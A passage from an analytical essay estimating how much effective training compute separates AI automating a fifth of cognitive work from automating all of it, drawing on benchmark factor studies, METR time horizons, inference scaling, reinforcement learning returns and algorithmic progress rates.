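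The results for AI depend on which models and tests researchers include. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), studied only 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 75 percent. It also warns that many benchmarks may simply measure the same thing.

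The result is weaker across a wider range of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers computer use, images and games as well as science and mathematics, and the main factor, general capability, accounts for only about half the variation in scores. A smaller second factor, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at acting as agents from those that are better with images and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this factor "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models dominate the first group.

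The general factor may also have weakened over time. Krakauer split models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The main factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Reasoning methods could explain the drop if they help much more with some tasks than others. However, the later figure comes from four models, which Krakauer cautions are too few to establish a second factor.

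Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, and scores in mathematics, coding and science would have risen together even if developers had worked on each separately for those six years.

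Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though training on one speciality might still help with others.

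A better test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If scores on it closely followed models' general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### What a common factor implies for the gap

Even a perfect common factor is compatible with a wide gap. Suppose AI's general ability x rises by one unit with each OOM of compute, and AI can do a task when x exceeds the task's difficulty. If drafting an email has a difficulty of 2 and surgery a difficulty of 8, the margins by which a model passes or fails are:

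email margin = x − 2

surgery margin = x − 8

The two margins have a correlation of exactly 1 across models, because every increase in x raises both by the same amount. Surgery still takes six OOMs more compute, because the gap depends on how much ability each task requires, which a correlation between abilities doesn't measure. Epoch AI's index likewise puts all models on one scale, yet places school mathematics and research mathematics 46 points apart.

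The absence of a common factor does not imply a wide gap either. Suppose skills did not overlap, each took the same compute to train, and one model had to learn them all. Training it to do all the work would take five times the compute needed for a fifth of the work, which is a gap of only 0.7 OOMs. The gap is wide only if some tasks take much more compute to learn than others.

A deep general ability would still be some evidence against the longest tails, because AI could learn from plentiful data in one field and apply what it learned in another where data are scarce. Fewer tasks would then need their own expensive training. In the contingent world, AI would improve at the last few tasks only if developers paid for the necessary data and training. The benchmark results aren't strong evidence for either world, and they mostly leave out the physical skills that may be hardest for AI.

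Some of the factor studies also relate ability to model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between Burnell's comprehension factor and the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Size explained only 25 percent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Larger models tend to score higher on both factors, but these results can't be converted into an effective FLOP gap without knowing how much of each factor a job requires.

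### A narrow gap and a sudden jump

Developers could cross the gap quickly because it is narrow or because they make a jump, gaining a lot of effective compute, or its equivalent in ability, all at once. If the gap is one OOM and effective compute grows steadily by 0.7 OOMs a year, they would cross in about 17 months without a jump. A new algorithm worth five OOMs would take them most of the way across a six-OOM gap in a single step, but the gap would still be six OOMs wide.

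The threshold argument supports a narrow gap if AI becomes general when developers train a familiar design with slightly more compute. It supports a sudden jump in ability if generality depends on a key insight that someone suddenly discovers. That discovery doesn't change the gap's width in 2020-FLOP if 2020 algorithms could match it with enough compute. Otherwise, the gap can't be measured in that unit.

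AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. For instance, one computer chess program in 2007 equaled a bit over five years. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified about five, although it had not finished looking. One of them was nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of weight.

They suggest that investment helps explain why jumps are rare in things people value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make such a gun. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also be much more expensive. Similarly, if developers expected a threshold in AI, they would spend heavily to reach it early, which would spread out the gains even if ability rose steeply at the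 threshold.

Davidson tentatively estimated about a 6 percent chance of a jump equal to more than ten years of progress around the human range. Ten years of progress is five OOMs at the average of 0.5 OOMs a year that he used for human investment, which is enough to cross his central estimate of the gap at once. Mostly because of such jumps, he added about ten percentage points to his model's probability that takeoff would last less than a year.

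However, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if progress was continuous, because the gap might be narrow and effective compute might be growing very quickly by then.

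## How task length affects the compute needed

Much paid work consists of projects that last for weeks or months, and AI has generally managed short tasks before long ones. If long tasks take far more training compute, the gap must be wide. Two measures with similar names bear on this. *Training horizon length* is how long a model must act during training, on average, before it is possible to tell whether a change to the model helped. *Time horizon* is the length of task that a finished model can complete. Davidson had only training horizon length, because researchers did not start publishing time horizons until 2025.

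### Waiting for feedback during training

Training horizon length comes from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, the forecast of AGI's compute needs on which Davidson built his own. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right. A model that runs a business might have to act for months before anyone could tell whether a change had made it better or worse. In Cotra's framework, this wait multiplies the cost of training:

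training compute = FLOP per second to run the model × training horizon in seconds × number of data points

A data point here is a stretch of work long enough to judge. If the first automated tasks need feedback every second and the last ones need it once a year, training for the last ones takes about 30 million times as much compute, or 7.5 orders of magnitude more. This assumes that the model for the last tasks is at least as large and needs as many data points.

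In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson considers that example too extreme. He guesses that early automation will need somewhat longer horizons and AGI somewhat shorter ones. One month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so he concludes, "extremely" tentatively, that the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

He gives this evidence a weight of only two out of five. People dispute whether training horizon length is a useful concept, and he does not know whether AI at the 20 percent mark would have a very different horizon from AGI. If both needed monthly feedback, the horizon would raise the compute needed for both equally and leave the gap unchanged. He takes the argument more seriously if AGI needs 10³⁸ 2020-FLOP or more, because very long horizons would be a likely reason for such a high requirement, while AI with short horizons could still do a lot of valuable work. This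 is part of why his best guess for the gap rises to five or six OOMs in that case.

### Whether developers paid that price

AI agents can now do tasks that take a person many hours, and their developers almost certainly spent less than the formula implies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completes about half of the software tasks that take a person 16 hours. If each token of GPT-4's training counts as a one-second data point, and Mythos needed the same number of 16-hour data points, its training would have taken 57,600 times as much compute as GPT-4's, or about 10³⁰ FLOP. That would cost more than $3 trillion at the chip price Davidson used, and over $100 billion even if algorithms had become 30 times as efficient since GPT-4.

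Developers avoided this compute requirement mainly by pre-training models on text, so the models had much less left to learn from reinforcement learning on long tasks. Many long tasks, such as programming, also provide feedback along the way.

The argument still partly applies to work that lacks such feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If AI can't learn such work from text and shorter tasks, developers may still need training horizons of months for some of the last tasks to be automated.

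### How METR measures time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes with 50 percent reliability. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

METR's later version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure. It then runs each AI about six times on every task and fits a curve:

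ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α rises with the AI's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
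| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon grew 240-fold in about 37 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace has continued, the best models of December 2026 have a time horizon of about 50 hours, or six working days.

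The newest time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the older ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The range is this wide because the test contains few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

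The FLOP gap depends more on the ratios between time horizons than on their exact values, and the ratios seem more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Systematic errors could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

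### From task length to training compute

To use time horizons as evidence about the gap, we need to know how much the length of tasks AI can do grows with each tenfold increase in compute. A 2025 LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across all models with both figures, time horizon rose as the 0.694th power of compute, so models with ten times the compute could do tasks about five times as long. For OpenAI's GPT models alone, the exponent was 0.509, which corresponds to tasks 3.2 times as long, but that fit has only four data points.

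Suppose, for illustration, that AI reaches the 20 percent mark when it can do tasks that take one working day, and 100 percent when it can do tasks that take a working year. A year has about 250 working days, so:

OOMs needed = log₁₀(250) ÷ exponent = 2.4 ÷ exponent

The result is 3.5 orders of magnitude with the exponent for all models and 4.7 with the exponent for GPT models. Both are close to Davidson's best guess of four.

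These OOMs measure raw compute, but the gap is in effective compute. Newer models had better algorithms as well as more compute, and the fit counts the gains from both as gains from compute. Qwen2 72B, for instance, took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. Time horizon correlated more closely with release date than with compute. The fit also leaves out many of the models with the longest horizons, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, because Epoch AI had no compute figures for them.

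If each year raw compute grew by 0.7 OOMs and algorithms became three times as efficient, each OOM of raw compute came with nearly 0.7 OOMs of algorithmic progress. Correcting for this turns the 3.5 and 4.7 OOMs of raw compute into roughly 5.8 and 7.9 OOMs of effective compute.

### Separating compute from algorithms

A cleaner approach is to compare models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They assumed that algorithms multiply compute, as in Davidson's framework:

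log(time horizon) = constant + γ × [log(algorithmic efficiency) + log(training compute)]

Within one model family the efficiency term is fixed, so the slope of the line gives γ, which is estimated at 0.454. Ten times the effective compute therefore lengthens the tasks a model can do by a factor of 2.8, and going from one-day to one-year tasks takes 5.3 OOMs more effective compute.

The fit covers about four OOMs of compute, and a single slope explains about 95 percent of the variation within each group of models. But it uses only two families of models, neither close to the 2026 frontier. The researchers inferred the time horizons of the Qwen models from other benchmarks, and they measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. There were also signs that each further OOM increased the time horizon by less. If this continues, reaching year-long tasks would take more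 than 5.3 OOMs.

With γ known, Whitfill and colleagues could work out how fast algorithms had improved:

growth of algorithms = growth of time horizon ÷ γ − growth of compute

The estimate is about 3.5 times a year, which agrees well with earlier estimates. But its 95 percent range runs from about 2 to 37 times, so the agreement could easily be luck.

Algorithmic progress may also be less separate from compute growth than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the rebalancing of model size and data, which both help more at larger scale. If so, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms would be a result of growing compute.

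The table compares the estimates in effective compute. It adds one from Epoch AI's index, where doubling task length once corresponded to about 5 points and one OOM to about 10 points. The last row divides the growth in time horizon from GPT-4 to Mythos by growth in effective compute of 1.1 OOMs a year.

| Basis | Task length per OOM | One working day to one working year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models, corrected for algorithms | 2.0 times | 7.9 OOMs |
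| All models, corrected for algorithms | 2.6 times | 5.8 OOMs |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2.8 times | 5.3 OOMs |
| Epoch AI's index | 4 times | 4.0 OOMs |
| GPT-4 to Mythos | 5 times | 3.4 OOMs |

Only the last row includes the long-task agents of 2026, but it depends heavily on the assumed growth of effective compute. If algorithms improved faster than threefold a year in that period, perhaps because of reinforcement learning, each OOM of effective compute brought a smaller gain than the table shows.

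All of these figures are above 2.4 OOMs, the increase that 250 times longer tasks would require if compute rose in proportion to task length, as Cotra's formula implies for training horizons. Longer tasks have required a more than proportional increase in effective compute, even though developers did not need month-long feedback. Much of that compute presumably went into making models better at everything, including each step of a long task.

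### Which task lengths mark the ends of the gap

The choice of one day and one year matters as much as the exponent:

| Range of task lengths | Increase | OOMs at 5 times per OOM | OOMs at 2.8 times per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week to one year | 50 times | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| One working day to one year | 250 times | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| One hour to one year | 2,000 times | 4.7 | 7.3 |

There is little evidence for any of these ranges. METR stresses that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs with eight-hour days. The people in its tests, like new hires or freelancers, lack background knowledge of the project, so someone who knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, unlike most office work.

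The upper end has a different problem, because Davidson divides work into the smallest possible tasks, and few of those take a year. Taken literally, his definition might let AI reach 100 percent without finishing a long project, because it could do each of the short pieces. But someone still has to choose the pieces, keep them consistent and notice in month six that a decision from month one was wrong. These are cognitive tasks too, and they arise only in long projects.

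METR similarly counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share the work. It counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. If most year-long projects can easily be split up, AI with a time horizon far below a year could do nearly all paid work, and the effective FLOP gap would be narrower than the table suggests.

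### Failure at a constant rate

Why should longer tasks be harder at all? The simplest explanation is that they give AI more chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that AI's results on METR's tasks fit a constant failure rate, as Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, explain. If a task has n steps and AI gets each one right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ. In terms of time horizon:

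chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

An AI with a 16-hour time horizon would then succeed 25 percent of the time on 32-hour tasks and 6 percent of the time on 64-hour tasks. It would reach 80 percent on tasks of about five hours, and 99 percent only on tasks of 14 minutes or less.

If this model is right, year-long tasks don't require any abilities beyond those needed for day-long tasks. AI has to make 250 times fewer fatal mistakes per hour, which developers could achieve by steadily reducing the error rate. That would support extending the trend to longer tasks.

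Mineault and colleagues tested the model by comparing the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80 percent and 50 percent of the time. If the failure rate is constant, the 80 percent length should be about 0.32 times the 50 percent length. The ratio was roughly that for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but about 0.2 for GPT-4 and later models up to Mythos. A lower ratio means that the risk of failure per hour falls as the task goes on. For people, the ratio is 0.04.

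Suppose the success curves follow a Weibull distribution, a common choice for failure rates that change over time. The chance of success on a task ten times as long as the time horizon is then 0.1 percent with a constant failure rate, about 3 percent with the ratio for recent AI, and about 21 percent with the ratio for people. Although people fail at many short tasks, their success rate falls much more slowly than AI's as tasks get longer.

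The ratio for AI has barely changed since GPT-4, although the time horizon grew 240-fold. Developers have apparently made each step more reliable without giving models the ability to recover from errors as humans do. So there is no sign here, at least up to Mythos, that AI has crossed the error-correction threshold that would narrow the gap. Mineault and colleagues suspect that models lack metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own work and changing course when it goes badly.

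Results on individual tasks cast doubt on the idea that failures are random. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every hour carried the same risk of failure, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results. The constant failure rate is therefore an average over many tasks, and whether AI can do a particular task depends largely on something other than its length.

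### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Converting task length to compute works only if longer tasks are usually harder. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, then compared it with the time people needed.

Length predicted difficulty well over the whole set, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many of the models in the 2025 LessWrong post had horizons in or near this flat stretch, so its figure of five times per OOM may be too optimistic for longer tasks. But progress did not stall after this stretch, and the time horizon grew sevenfold in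 the eight months from GPT-5 to Mythos.

METR's older tasks take at most about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty must stay the same for longer tasks. Difficulty might level off again, because a three-month project may require little beyond what a one-month project does, or it might rise steeply. Most of the step from one-day to one-year tasks falls in this unmeasured range.

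Task length is a poorer guide to AI performance outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans took had little to do with AI's success at understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to look at other kinds of work, including computer use and self-driving. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

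Work that calls for judgement seems to lag even within AI research. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing a gap that large would take roughly two to three and a half OOMs at the rates above.

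These differences between kinds of work could widen the gap more than task length does. Suppose AI passes the 20 percent mark mostly through tasks like those in METR's test, and its time horizon for the hardest kinds of work is 100 times shorter. Raising that shorter horizon to match would take another three to four and a half OOMs, even if no task in the economy were longer than a day.

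## How to count compute for models that reason at length

The estimates so far all assume that a training run has a single value of effective compute. That value is hard to determine for reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and users can then choose how long the model reasons. The same trained model can score very differently depending on that choice, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on competition mathematics. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much inference compute (compute used to run the trained model) we allow at 20 percent automation and at full automation.

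### Trading training for inference

Davidson discussed this trade-off in 2023. His main example is an OpenAI experiment in which a model generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second step chose the best. This helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Under compute-optimal scaling, a model that much larger would take nearly three orders of magnitude (OOMs) more training compute. But OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models on the same amount of text regardless of size, so the larger model used only about 1.5 OOMs more.

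Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off more systematically by training versions of AlphaZero to play the board game Hex. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a version with ten times the training compute needed 15 times less compute during play to reach the same standard. Reducing training compute by one OOM therefore requires about 1.2 OOMs more inference compute.

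Language models seem to follow a similar rule. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70 percent using 111,300 tokens, while those trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports that replacing one OOM of training compute takes 1.4 OOMs of inference compute, although these two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 OOMs. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two OOMs.

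The trade-off has limits. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, though newer models could usually use more. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that long reasoning can lower performance because the model carries early mistakes forward. Davidson thought the trade might in theory continue almost indefinitely, but the reviewer of his draft built a theoretical model in which it stops at about three OOMs.

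Davidson estimated that extra inference could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. He reasoned that by the time developers could train AGI, they could run roughly 10 trillion copies of it, far more than they would need. They could instead train a weaker model earlier and give each copy more time to think.

We can work out how far this goes. Suppose developers make the training run x OOMs smaller, and each OOM saved costs r OOMs of inference. They also have x OOMs less hardware, because they are doing this earlier. The output they can get, measured in copies of AGI, is then:

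log₁₀(copies) = 13 − x − r × x

If developers need the output of a billion AGIs, the left side is 9 and x is 4 ÷ (1 + r). They save 2 OOMs if r is 1, which matches an example Davidson gives. They save 1.7 if r is 1.4, and 1.3 if r is 2. The measured exchange rates therefore support the lower half of his range. Automating AI research alone would take far fewer copies, so developers could save more if longer reasoning kept helping.

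Davidson left this trade-off out of his main results. When he included it, full automation came about five years earlier.

### Which end of the gap moves further

A smaller training run for full automation doesn't necessarily mean a narrower gap, because extra inference also helps AI reach the 20 percent mark:

new gap = old gap − (OOMs saved at 100 percent − OOMs saved at 20 percent)

If inference saves two OOMs on both the easiest fifth of tasks and the hardest tasks, a four-OOM gap stays the same. If it saves two OOMs only on the hardest tasks, the gap falls to two. If it saves two OOMs only on the easiest fifth, the gap grows to six.

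Some experiments suggest that extra inference compute helps more on hard tasks. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) had a model answer 1,000 questions 20 times each, sorted the questions by how often the model succeeded, and then gave it 15 to 20 times as much inference compute. The last column of the table converts the gains into training compute, using the earlier example of a benchmark where going from 10 to 90 percent takes four OOMs.

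| Questions | Original accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4 percent | 2.2 | 0.5 OOMs |
| Medium | 53.0 percent | 8.5 | 0.3 OOMs |
| Hard | 8.4 percent | 9.0 | 0.8 OOMs |

The gain on the hard questions was four times the gain on the easy ones when measured in percentage points, but only about 0.3 OOMs larger when measured in training compute. A difference of that size would barely narrow the gap.

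Other evidence points the opposite way. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of sampling several answers and choosing the best. It finds that extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and there is a good way to score the answers, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Ruiloba Portilla found something similar with two OpenAI models, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while the smaller one gained more on some easier benchmarks.

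These results are compatible if extra inference helps most with tasks that are just beyond a model's reach. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This is 63 percent if p is 1 percent, but only 1 percent if p is 0.01 percent. The model already solved the "hard" questions in the first experiment 8 percent of the time. Difficulty also depends on the model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) reports that a model's own success rate predicted the value of extra inference better than human difficulty ratings did.

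Many of the last tasks to be automated are poorly suited to long reasoning and repeated attempts. A surgeon has to respond within a fraction of a second and can't try an operation 100 times and keep the best result, and there may be no reliable way to score a business plan. Mathematics and programming allow both long reasoning and repeated attempts, but AI is already strong in these fields. Extra inference therefore seems more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it for the full range of cognitive tasks, though it could narrow the gap for remote work whose results are easy to check.

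### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is part of training, so its compute counts towards the gap. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may improve a model less than a FLOP of pre-training. In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated the difference from graphs that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models.

On OpenAI's graphs for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. That is about half the gain, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later graph covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

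Ord concluded that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model as much as three times as much inference. Comparisons between models were consistent with this. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

Ord then compared both with pre-training. He took 1,000 times more inference to be worth about 100 times more pre-training, which was the usual step between GPT generations. This gives:

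1 OOM of reinforcement learning ≈ 0.5 OOMs of inference ≈ 0.33 OOMs of pre-training

By this estimate, an improvement as large as the one from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Ord attributes the low returns partly to sparse feedback, which also helps explain why AlphaStar took so much compute to train.

At first, developers used so little compute for reinforcement learning that scaling it up added little to total training compute. The table shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total from different starting points.

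| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Rise in total training compute | Improvement, in equivalent pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of pre-training | 0.04 OOMs | 0.33 OOMs |
| 10 percent of pre-training | 0.26 OOMs | 0.33 OOMs |
| Equal to pre-training | 0.74 OOMs | 0.33 OOMs |

In the first two rows, the model improves by more than expected from the added compute, so an outsider would probably credit better algorithms. In the third, it improves by less than half as much as expected. xAI seems to have already reached this point, judging by a chart it showed at Grok 4's launch. If Ord is right, developers will need more raw compute to cross the rest of the gap than the early success of reasoning models implied.

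Ord's estimate relies heavily on one company's graphs and one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 graphs. Five months earlier, Redwood Research had been more optimistic. It expected fairly steady gains on software engineering and similar tasks for at least two or three more orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning, and was more concerned about the supply of practice problems. It also guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had already used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training, while Ord thought it had used much less. If Redwood Research is right, the period when reinforcement learning used little compute compared with pre-training was already ending with o3.

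Progress has remained fast since Ord wrote, with time horizons growing sevenfold between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview. This is consistent with his argument, because he expected longer reasoning to keep improving results and because better algorithms can raise the return on each FLOP. Developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

Developers may also turn inference back into training. They can have a model reason at length about many problems, then train its successor on the best answers so that it needs less time to reach them. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this are in place, since the cost of running a standard collection of tests at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year. But the data don't show how much developers do it. The compute used to generate the answers should count as training compute, or the successor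 will look far more efficient than it is.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers need some way to express improvements like these as training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a measure called compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score after an improvement, such as access to a calculator. They then estimate C′, the training compute that the unimproved model would have needed for the same score:

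compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 10 is worth one OOM. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. Most of the improvements in the survey had gains of more than 5.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
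|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Training on cleaned scientific text, then taking a majority vote | Over 6 on two science benchmarks; over 2,000 on two in mathematics | Over 16 times in science; over 64 in mathematics |
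| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on some other language tests; none on many | Unchanged |

InstructGPT shows why a gain on one benchmark need not apply to others. Its 3,900-fold gain is 3.6 OOMs, almost as large as Davidson's estimate of the entire gap. But the extra training mostly taught the model to do what users asked and brought no improvement on many language tests. Extra pre-training tends to help with a much wider range of tasks. If we counted the full 3.6 OOMs as progress across the gap, we would badly overestimate how much closer AI had come to doing all cognitive work.

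Multiplying the gains from several improvements is also risky. Two methods may correct the same mistakes, and a method may work better in large models than in small ones, as step-by-step reasoning usually does. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' experiments. They have little confidence in individual figures, most of which are lower bounds, but consider the results informative about the typical size of a gain.

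Ideally, we would measure the gain separately on the tasks AI masters early and those it masters last, because a larger gain on the early tasks widens the FLOP gap.

### How fast algorithms improve

The same problems affect estimates of yearly algorithmic progress. Davidson conservatively assumed that the efficiency of algorithms would double every two and a half years, or improve about 1.3-fold a year. Most later estimates are much higher:

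- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate of 2.8-fold a year for language models, based on how well they predict text.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.
- Redwood Research guesses 4.5-fold for practical tasks, since reinforcement learning and better data can improve these without improving text prediction.
- Ho and colleagues looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but they had few data points and consider the method unreliable.
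- *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on regulating advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

Some of the highest figures may reflect how much easier it is to catch up with an existing model than to build a better one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a small model on a larger model's explanations is worth about a tenfold increase in compute. The small model looks very efficient only because someone has already trained the large one. The method helps much less when a developer is trying to build the most capable model yet.

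We can see how much the choice of rate matters by adding up the effective compute that developers gained between 2020 and 2026. The largest known training run grew from 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 to 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, an increase of 3.2 OOMs. If undisclosed runs followed the trend of fivefold growth a year, raw compute grew by 4.2 OOMs over the six years.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | OOMs from algorithms | Total with 3.2 OOMs of raw compute | Total with 4.2 OOMs of raw compute |
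|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson's assumption) | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 2-fold | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 4.5-fold | 3.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 6-fold | 4.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 10-fold | 6.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 60-fold | 10.7 | 13.9 | 14.9 |

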